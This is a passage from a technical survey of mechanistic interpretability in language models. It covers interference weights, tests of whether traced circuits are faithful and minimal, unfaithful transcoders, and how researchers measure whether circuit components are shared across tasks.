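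Most virtual weights are much harder to interpret because of superposition. In the 120-degree layout, a later feature that reads direction 1 has a weight of −0.5 from feature 2, whether or not the two features are related. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such weights interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. When they trained two small networks on the same task from different random starts, the useful weights were similar in both networks, but the interference weights were unrelated. They say that avoiding interference was the main reason for studying graphs of single prompts, since these graphs include only active features.

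With 30 million features, there are hundreds of trillions of virtual weights, too many to test one by one. A cheaper filter is to multiply each weight by how active the earlier feature tends to be when the later one is active:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

This removes connections between features that never occur together, and Ameisen and colleagues found the remaining ones easier to interpret. But it also removes real inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably prevents another from activating never occurs with it. Virtual weights also omit effects that pass through attention. Interpreting them has worked better among features from a narrow domain, such as those active on two-digit sums.

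### Interference in a one-layer model

Turner and colleagues chose a model small enough that they could measure interference directly. It has one layer and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features, added an error term to keep the outputs the same, and wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. This turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million explicit weights.

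The direct path from the current token to the next shows where the extra weights come from. The model stores this path as two matrices of 4,096 by 256, about 2.1 million numbers. Multiplying them gives a weight for every pair of tokens, or 16.8 million weights. Training can't set all of these weights independently, so improving one changes others.

After the token "IN", the largest weight on the direct path favours "utions". This weight does only harm, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. When the model spells out "ACETYLCHOLINE", the weight makes the correct final "E" less likely. The model still gets the word right because the other paths all give "E" some support and give "utions" little.

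Turner and colleagues measured two properties of the weights. Effectiveness is the estimated change in the model's output probabilities if the weight is removed. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, and a negative value means the weight does harm. A weight's size predicted neither property well. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text were helpful and made sense, but the largest weights for a feature that responds mostly to French word endings were related to Arabic script. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

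Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, so the probability of the correct next token fell by about 1 per cent on average. Removing 85 per cent raised the loss by 0.07 nats and lowered that probability by about 7 per cent. A researcher can therefore ignore most of the explicit weights, because they contribute almost nothing.

The 15 per cent that remain are still about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times the original model's parameter count. When the researchers kept only 1 per cent, which is close to that parameter count, performance became much worse. A better filter would probably not help much, because close to half of the weights in a random sample were at least slightly helpful. Keeping 90 per cent of the total helpfulness might take only 2.4 per cent of the weights, but this estimate adds up the weights' separate effects and ignores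 the effect of removing many at once.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the obstacle is using individual tokens as the units. A rule such as "a token that ends a word is followed by one that starts a word" takes a huge number of weights when written token by token, but might take very few if the units were kinds of token.

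## Checking that the circuit is real

A tracing method keeps the highest-scoring parts, so it returns a circuit even if the behaviour depends a little on every part of the model. Researchers use four main tests to check whether these parts account for the behaviour.

### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality and necessity

Let $m$ measure how well a model does a task, for instance by the difference between two logits, averaged over many prompts. Write $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(C)$ for the circuit with everything else ablated, $m(M\setminus C)$ for the model with only the circuit ablated, and $m(\emptyset)$ for the model with every part ablated. Arora and colleagues score a circuit by

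$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

Faithfulness is the share of the performance gap that the circuit recovers on its own, and completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is removed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

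The full model passes both tests trivially, so a circuit also has to be small. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measure minimality as the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit keeps. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, look for edges that the circuit could do without. For each edge $e$, they compute the average change in the circuit's score $s$ when they remove it:

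$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,s(C) - s(C \text{ without } e)\,\bigr|$$

The last test is for necessity, meaning that removing the circuit damages the task. Removing a large enough piece of almost any network does some damage, so the test needs a control. Ablating the circuit should do more harm than ablating a random set $R$ in, say, 90 per cent of draws. $R$ should match the circuit in both size and type of component. A whole MLP block usually matters more than one attention head, so ablating a circuit of MLP blocks would do more harm than ablating random sets of heads, whatever the task.

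A circuit can easily pass one test and fail another. Suppose a model has three parts, A, B and N. A and B can each produce the right answer almost on their own, and N does nothing. The full model scores 4.5, and with all three parts ablated it scores 0.5 (these numbers are invented).

| Circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Score without it | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
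| A and B | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and N | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who checked only faithfulness would accept A as the circuit, although the model performs almost as well without it. Adding B makes the circuit complete but makes minimality harder to show. Removing A from the pair lowers performance by only 0.8 and removing B by only 0.4, so both may look unnecessary in a test that removes one part at a time.

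Now suppose that A and B both depend on a fourth part, P. The circuit of P and A has a faithfulness of 0.9 and a completeness of 0, because B can't work without P. It has no superfluous parts, but it omits B. Wang and colleagues used a stricter version of completeness for their indirect-object circuit. They removed the same parts from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. In this example, removing A would leave the circuit with 0.5 and the model with 3.7, which would show that the circuit is missing something. But this test requires searching through many possible sets of parts to remove.

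### Choices that change the score

In the original test, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation on whole heads at particular positions in the sentence, and the indirect-object circuit recovered 87 per cent of the logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated that test with small changes. The circuit was specified as a set of edges, and when Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that on a typical prompt the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Resample ablation, which replaces each activation with one from a corrupted prompt instead of an average, also lowered them, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant.

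The order of the arithmetic also changed the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89 per cent, while calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138 per cent. On the real circuit the second method also gave much higher figures, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. An average near 100 per cent can therefore include many prompts on which the circuit behaves quite unlike the model.

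The logit difference also leaves out every word except the two names. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" 11, and the circuit gives them 9 and 5. The circuit has recovered the whole difference, but if it also gives "the" a logit of 12, its top prediction is "the". Measuring accuracy would reveal this, and so would measuring the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's and the circuit's probabilities for every possible next word.

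The type of ablation also affects which edges appear to belong to the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries information from the input to an attention head, and the model uses only each character's position from it. Positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping in an activation from another prompt preserves that information, and the edge appears irrelevant. Setting the edge to zero removes the information and breaks the program. Three automatic search methods had previously seemed to miss the correct circuit because they used one kind of ablation while the answer key was based on the other. When the two matched, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

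So the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation on the indirect-object sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so the resulting circuit only has to choose the name. With zero ablation, the circuit would also have to include the parts that determine that a name comes next. The choice of corrupted prompt has a similar effect. In the Colosseum example, it determined whether patching picked out the landmark or the language. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

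Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect of another of these choices on five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models saw five random words, a sixth, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and had to produce the sixth. The researchers extracted circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one by one and removes those whose removal changes the output little. When they kept only the edges shared by circuits from several kinds of input, the largest model's accuracy was 12 per cent. When they kept every outgoing edge of any component that contributed a shared edge, as most studies do, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. Testing edges instead of whole components thus lowered the score here but raised it in the other study, which rules out a simple correction factor.

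The type of ablation mattered here too. In the four larger models, the full circuits were 88 to 96 per cent accurate under resample ablation, the method ACDC had used to find them. Accuracy under mean ablation was 14 to 68 per cent across all five models, and under zero ablation it was close to chance in the larger ones.

### Treating "this is the circuit" as a hypothesis

A faithfulness of 87 per cent has no obvious pass mark. In 2024, Shi and colleagues replaced such percentages with statistical tests. Their equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model on individual prompts. If the two are interchangeable, each should win about half the time, or

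$$\left|\,P(\text{circuit outscores model}) - \tfrac12\,\right| < 0.1$$

The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of what remains are still statistically related to the full model's. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit, removes an edge of that path, and records how much the score changes. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than removing these randomly added edges does.

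They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
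| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that partially passed came from very small transformers. A pass is also weaker evidence than a fail, because it means only that the data showed no flaw, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real flaw. About half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed without loss of faithfulness.

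These circuits still did far better than random ones. Shi and colleagues built random circuits from complete paths between input and output, which is a fairer comparison than using scattered edges that may not connect. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model.

The researchers also tested whether the circuits were necessary. Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random parts of the rest of the model. Surprisingly, for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, ablating the circuit also did more damage than ablating the entire model. This happened when they replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros, so they concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

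### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits could pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR without error when the rest of the network was removed.

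They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, and there were about 45,500 in total. One neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we set the threshold for true between 0 and 1, and AND if we set it between 1 and 2. Both readings are accurate, but they lead to different accounts of how the network computes XOR.

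Starting from the algorithm did not help. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for each. They used the standard of causal abstraction, which requires interventions on the network to have the same results as the matching interventions on the algorithm. Both algorithms met this standard perfectly, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the neurons.

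As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of competing circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of these multiple explanations may not be a problem. The 85 circuits had to make zero errors but did not have to be minimal, so some may differ only in connections that do nothing. XOR also has just four possible inputs, so there are few cases where competing explanations could give different predictions. But neither point explains the hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit, and Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

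One reply, which they discuss themselves, is that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts what the model will do and what interventions will change. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. Defenders of patching along chosen directions have similarly answered the worry about dormant pathways by pointing out that their method still predicts and controls behaviour.

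This reply works well for explanations that make the same predictions in every context. But a claim of reuse also covers contexts that weren't used to find the circuit, and two explanations that fit the original prompts equally well may make different predictions there. A researcher can then test the new context directly, without first showing that only one explanation fits the original prompts.

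Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. They ran ACDC three times on fresh samples of the same kind of input. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges appeared in all three circuits. But the circuits did about as well on each other's test data as on their own, with average accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 in the five models.

They also extracted separate circuits for rare and common words, which differed slightly more than circuits from repeated runs did. This difference does not show that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism, because edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range helped with the other ranges 81 to 97 per cent as much as with their own. The circuits were not fully interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on more common words, but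 those from more common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger.

Their tests could detect real differences. They trained small transformers to copy under one cue and to recall a memorised answer under another. In the six models where ablation had confirmed separate mechanisms, the same procedure found them. For ordinary use, they suggest repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

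### Stand-ins that compute something else

All of these tests assume that the circuit's units are part of the model, but most units in an attribution graph are part of a transcoder that imitates the MLP blocks. If a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation accurately, it at least describes what the activation contains. A transcoder describes a computation, and it can match the MLP blocks' outputs on all the training data while computing them differently.

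Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a minimal case. The model to imitate takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, which it can do with two neurons per number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responded to this input and produced the whole answer for it. The three ordinary features shifted so that they stayed inactive on it.

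The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because the memorised solution needs only one active feature for the repeated input, whereas the faithful solution needs three. The original model treats each number separately and has memorised nothing, so a researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly report that the model uses a lookup instead of a general rule.

A possible remedy is to make the transcoder match the model's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The first output depends only on the first input in the faithful solution, but also on the second and third in the memorised one, so their Jacobians differ even where their outputs agree. This requirement removed the memorised feature in the toy model. Olah calls the note very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

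Another weakness of cross-layer transcoders is that they can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). The February 2026 write-up describes a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature.

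The transcoder computed the answer using only eight first-layer features. Four detected the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and the other four detected cases where one of the XORs is false. A graph built from this transcoder would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, but the real network cannot compute the answer without its single second-layer neuron.

The incentive again comes from the penalty. Once a first-layer feature is active, having it also write to a later layer adds little to the penalty, which in the usual formula depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes. Two vectors of length 1 have a combined length of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, whereas two separate features in two layers would give a total of 2.

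The researchers looked for signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Single-layer transcoders, also trained jointly across all layers, showed no such imbalance. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers examined why the model continues a passage of the MIT software licence with "sell". The single-layer transcoders suggested that general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for words like "sell", while the cross-layer transcoder suggested pure memorisation.

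Changing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. This favours the first account, but nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer version could be right in this case. One reader objected that a mismatch matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The reply was that repeated addition and long multiplication give the same answer for every input but are still different computations.

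If the argument is correct, cross-layer transcoders are biased towards leaving out intermediate steps. A cross-layer graph without such a step is therefore only weak evidence that the model memorised its answer. The bias also makes any step that does appear more credible, such as the Texas step in the Dallas example, especially since swapping in California changed the answer. The direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful, because a transcoder could have created some of it.

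### Replications on a known circuit

A more direct check is to trace a circuit that researchers have already worked out by other means. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for the greater-than task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons in GPT-2 small lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on the same model and built a graph for a prompt about a war that began in 1711.

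The graph contained relevant features, but they looked less like a comparison than the neurons had. The strongest feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers, particularly those above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was exactly 11, which resembles a lookup table more than a rule. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another unexpectedly favoured even years after odd ones and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons".

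Goodfire chose these features from one prompt, while the 2023 study combined many. That difference alone could explain why some of the features are narrow. The known circuit is also an imperfect standard of comparison, because half its edges turned out to be unnecessary.

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a joint review of such work by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Several groups had independently rebuilt the method, mostly for small open models, and reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs were generally sensible but had gaps, and error nodes often blocked the important paths. The review also reports that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. For addition, attribution graphs show lookup features for combinations of inputs, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged along a helix. Both descriptions may fit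 the outputs on each prompt, but only the helix suggests a rule that covers all prompts.

The groups judged transcoders partly by a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to the input words rather than to error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than single-layer ones. This doesn't show that they avoid shortcuts, because a path that skips a real step still leads back to the input and counts fully toward the score. In another experiment, the researchers further trained a GPT-2 transcoder to make its predictions match the model's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

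## Measuring whether tasks share the same parts

Reuse involves at least two contexts, so a circuit that passes every check on one task is only a starting point. The usual next step is to trace a circuit for each task and count the parts the circuits share. This count can be high for reasons unrelated to a shared computation, and low even when the model does the same thing in both tasks.

### Overlap and its chance level

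The most common measure is the Jaccard index, which some papers call intersection over union. For circuits $A$ and $B$,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Jaccard similarity is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts across the two. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no parts in common. Two circuits of ten parts each that share five score 5/15, or 0.33.

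Some overlap happens by chance. If each circuit is a random fraction $p$ of the model's units, a given unit is in both with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. The expected index is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The overlap expected by chance is 0.053 for circuits that each contain 10 per cent of the units and 0.005 for circuits that each contain 1 per cent. A measured overlap of 0.05 is therefore about the chance level in the first case and ten times the chance level in the second.

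The formula assumes that every unit is equally likely to end up in a circuit, which is rarely true. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. Li and Subramani kept the top 10 per cent of these components, and on average 20 to 24 of the 24 they kept were MLP blocks, depending on the task. Two random sets, each with 22 MLP blocks and 2 heads, would share about 18.6 blocks, giving an index of 0.63 instead of the formula's 0.05. The actual overlap between tasks in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1, so the lowest values are no higher than those expected from random sets with the same mix of components.

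Depth has the same effect. Suppose a model has ten layers of ten heads, and two circuits each consist of five heads from layer 8. Choosing the heads at random from that layer gives an overlap of about 0.33, while choosing them from the whole model gives 0.03. Tracing methods are often biased towards later layers, so a fair baseline draws random units from the same layers as the circuit, as well as of the same types. Li and colleagues did this when they chose random heads to compare with their evidence-weighing heads.

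### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) made an early case for reuse in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They traced the indirect-object circuit again in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, and compared it with the circuit for a question about colours. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit, 25 appear in both, an index of 0.78, compared with about 0.04 for random sets of heads of the same sizes.

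The two circuits begin and end in the same way but differ in the middle. In both, early heads detect a repeated word, which is a name in one task and the object in the other, and late "mover" heads copy a name or a colour to the output. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, three other heads carry the object's identity to the end of the prompt and steer the mover heads towards its colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped those three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, close to the accuracy of guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers left accuracy at about 50 per cent.

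The model's poor accuracy on colours made a further test possible. It always named one of the three colours in the list, but it was wrong about half the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the two wrong colours. They did the same to one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes.

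The rise in accuracy alone is weak evidence, because the researchers used their knowledge of the wrong answers to adjust the heads. The changes in the mover heads are more informative. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. Adjusting the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works in both tasks, although the unmodified model does not use it effectively on questions about colours.

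Merullo and colleagues also traced two tasks that they expected to be different. The greater-than circuit had 18 components, of which 3 were in the indirect-object circuit and 4 in the colour circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 components, of which 4 were in both the indirect-object and colour circuits. All four were mover heads, and the capitals circuit had seven mover heads in total. Recalling a capital and finding a colour in a list have little in common except that the model has to move an answer to the end of the prompt, so shared mover heads may indicate only a shared last step.

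The overlap also shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the XL model's ten indirect-object heads behaved the same way on colour prompts, four as mover heads and one as a head that suppresses what it attends to. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so the most important heads can differ between two tasks even when both use the same kinds of head.

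### Six tasks, whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani wanted to know whether shared parts are specific to the tasks that share them or would appear in the circuit for any task. They used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and easy and hard science exam questions. The procedure was:

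1. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, score every unit and keep the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit.
2. Define the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of these prompt circuits.
3. Calculate what share of a prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit, on average. This measures how consistently the model uses the same units within a task.
4. Set the task's circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts. Then do the same with each of the other five tasks' circuits.

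The last step gives a measure of specificity. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the researcher ablates task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

They did all this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and with two kinds of unit.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that recurs, median (EAP-IG / RelP) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
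| Specificity gap, in percentage points (EAP-IG / RelP) | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating them usually did more damage than ablating random sets with the same number of heads and blocks, so they passed the necessity test. But ablating another task's circuit damaged performance on addition about as much as ablating addition's own circuit. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps, of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

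The neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. Even so, 3.9 per cent is far more than chance would produce. If each prompt's circuit were an independent random tenth of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in 500 of 1,000 circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, an average of 2,242 of the roughly 240,000 neurons did.

A test with sparse autoencoder features in the same model suggests why so few small units recur. On the indirect-object task, 256 features appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100 per cent. But ablating the top features for each prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A model could therefore follow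 one procedure for every pair of names even if its circuits share few small units, because the units that represent the names change.

The choice of scoring method affected overlap more than the choice of task. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The methods disagree partly because EAP-IG tends to select more MLP blocks than RelP, especially in the Gemma models, where these blocks make up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits. RelP also selects more components from later layers. A study that traced one task with EAP-IG and another with RelP could therefore report that the tasks use different parts when only the methods differ.

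Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one task, this time counting only parts that appeared for every prompt. On five of the six tasks, ablating the shared parts did the most damage. Ablating the parts exclusive to one task usually hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception, since ablating its exclusive parts removed 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. A whole-component circuit can therefore contain something specific to a task that the overlap figure does not show.

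They also tracked consistency in a sixth model, OLMo-2-1B, during pretraining on about 4 trillion tokens. For this model, they counted only heads and blocks that appeared in at least 95 per cent of a task's prompt circuits. These made up 44 to 67 per cent of a prompt's circuit during the first 32 billion tokens. The share then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training run, it was 7 to 19 per cent for addition and 19 to 26 per cent for the indirect-object task.

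These figures do not show that models begin with general computations and then break them up. They concern prompts within a single task, and accuracy on most of the tasks was close to chance for most of that period. A model that cannot yet add may treat all sums alike because it does nothing useful with the numbers. In a final stage of training on selected data, accuracy on the multiple-choice colour task rose from 38 to 98 per cent, and consistency rose to between 30 and 33 per cent.

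### The same task in different words

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests GPT-2 small on variants of the indirect-object task where the usual account of the circuit should fail. That account says the model discards any name that appears twice. One variant adds the sentence "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink, so both names appear twice and the rule gives no answer. The model still favoured "Mary" over "John" by 2.1 logits, compared with 3.5 on ordinary sentences.

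The original circuit did better than the full model on these sentences, with a difference of 2.7, or 129 per cent faithfulness. When a third "Mary" appeared, its faithfulness was 259 per cent. Nainani and colleagues traced these high scores to the test. The original circuit has paths into the duplicate-detecting heads only from the second "John", so the test ablates the corresponding paths from the repeated "Mary". The heads can then detect only "John", the wrong answer, as a repetition, which makes the task easier for the circuit than for the full model.

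They then looked for a circuit that matched the model's real behaviour. The new circuit had the same 26 heads and all 110 original edges, plus 10 edges from the second "Mary", an edge overlap of 92 per cent. With a third "Mary", it had 20 extra edges, for an overlap of 85 per cent. Some of this overlap arose because the researchers started with the old circuit and added paths. But a fresh search also ranked the same mover and inhibition heads highest.

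The head overlap is as high as it could be, but the original description of the algorithm, "discard the repeated name", still does not fit, because both names are now repeated. The inhibition heads receive signals about both, so something must determine which signal has more effect. Nainani and colleagues found that the model did better when "Mary" came first in the sentence, and they identified an early head that attends mainly to whichever name came first. The same heads can therefore be part of a more complicated procedure than the original description suggests.

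A model may not use the same circuit even for all ordinary sentences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M completed correctly, and found that the circuits cluster by sentence template. On two templates, GPT-2 small used the same late head but supplied it with different information, a difference that counting heads would miss. In one template, earlier features identified the indirect object as the second item in a pair. In the other, where the indirect object came first, the features responded to more general parallels in the sentence's structure.

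Switching from instructions to examples changes the wording more. A user can ask for the capital of Japan directly, or write "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", from which the model can infer the task. Earlier researchers had found that mostly different heads represented the task in the two cases. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* selected heads differently, by converting each head's output into the words it most strongly promotes. A head counted for a prompt if at least one of its top ten words described the task, such as "cities" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms. It counted for a prompting style if this happened on at least 10 per cent of the prompts.

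By this criterion, the two prompting styles share 73 per cent of heads on average across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. The earlier result may still be right, because the two methods detect different kinds of head.

The same paper included the kind of control that Li and Subramani ask for. The researchers took the heads' average activations from instructions or from examples and inserted them into a prompt containing only "Japan:". Both sets of activations improved the answers by similar amounts. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, even though related tasks use some of the same heads. One head that favoured "cities" on the capitals task favoured "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker. The heads accounted for 10 to 90 per cent of performance, depending on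 the task, so other parts of the model account for most of the performance on some tasks.

### Combining circuits

If a model builds complex operations from simpler ones, a researcher might be able to combine the circuits for those simpler operations. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this with a transformer of about 58 million parameters that they had trained to edit strings of symbols. For each of ten operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols, they learned which individual activations to keep and which to replace with their averages. Each circuit kept between 13 and 39 per cent of the activations.

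With circuits this large and unequal, the raw overlap can be misleading. The circuits for appending and prepending one string to another had the highest overlap, 0.46, but they contain 34 and 39 per cent of the activations, so chance would give about 0.22. The circuits for reversing and swapping had an overlap of 0.42, but each contains only 16 per cent of the activations, so chance would give about 0.09. The second pair exceeds chance by much more. These estimates of chance overlap are probably somewhat low, because the circuits are not spread evenly over the network. The copy circuit, for instance, contains almost no activations from the MLP blocks in the half of the model that produces the output.

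Overlap was also a poor guide to whether one circuit could do another's task. The reversing circuit got 1 per cent of swaps right, and the swapping circuit got 27 per cent of reversals right. By contrast, the circuit for repeating a whole string copied strings with 90 per cent accuracy, although its overlap with the copy circuit was only 0.27. The copy circuit never repeated a string correctly, which makes sense if repeating requires copying and something more. A single overlap score cannot show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

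Mondorf and colleagues then merged circuits by keeping every activation that was in either one. They tested this on the "echo" task, which is to copy a string and add its last symbol again. The repeating circuit was correct in 6 per cent of cases, the reversing circuit in none, and a merger of the two in 78 per cent. The merged circuit was worse at the original tasks, with accuracy falling from 86 to 69 per cent on repeating and from 96 to 10 per cent on reversing.

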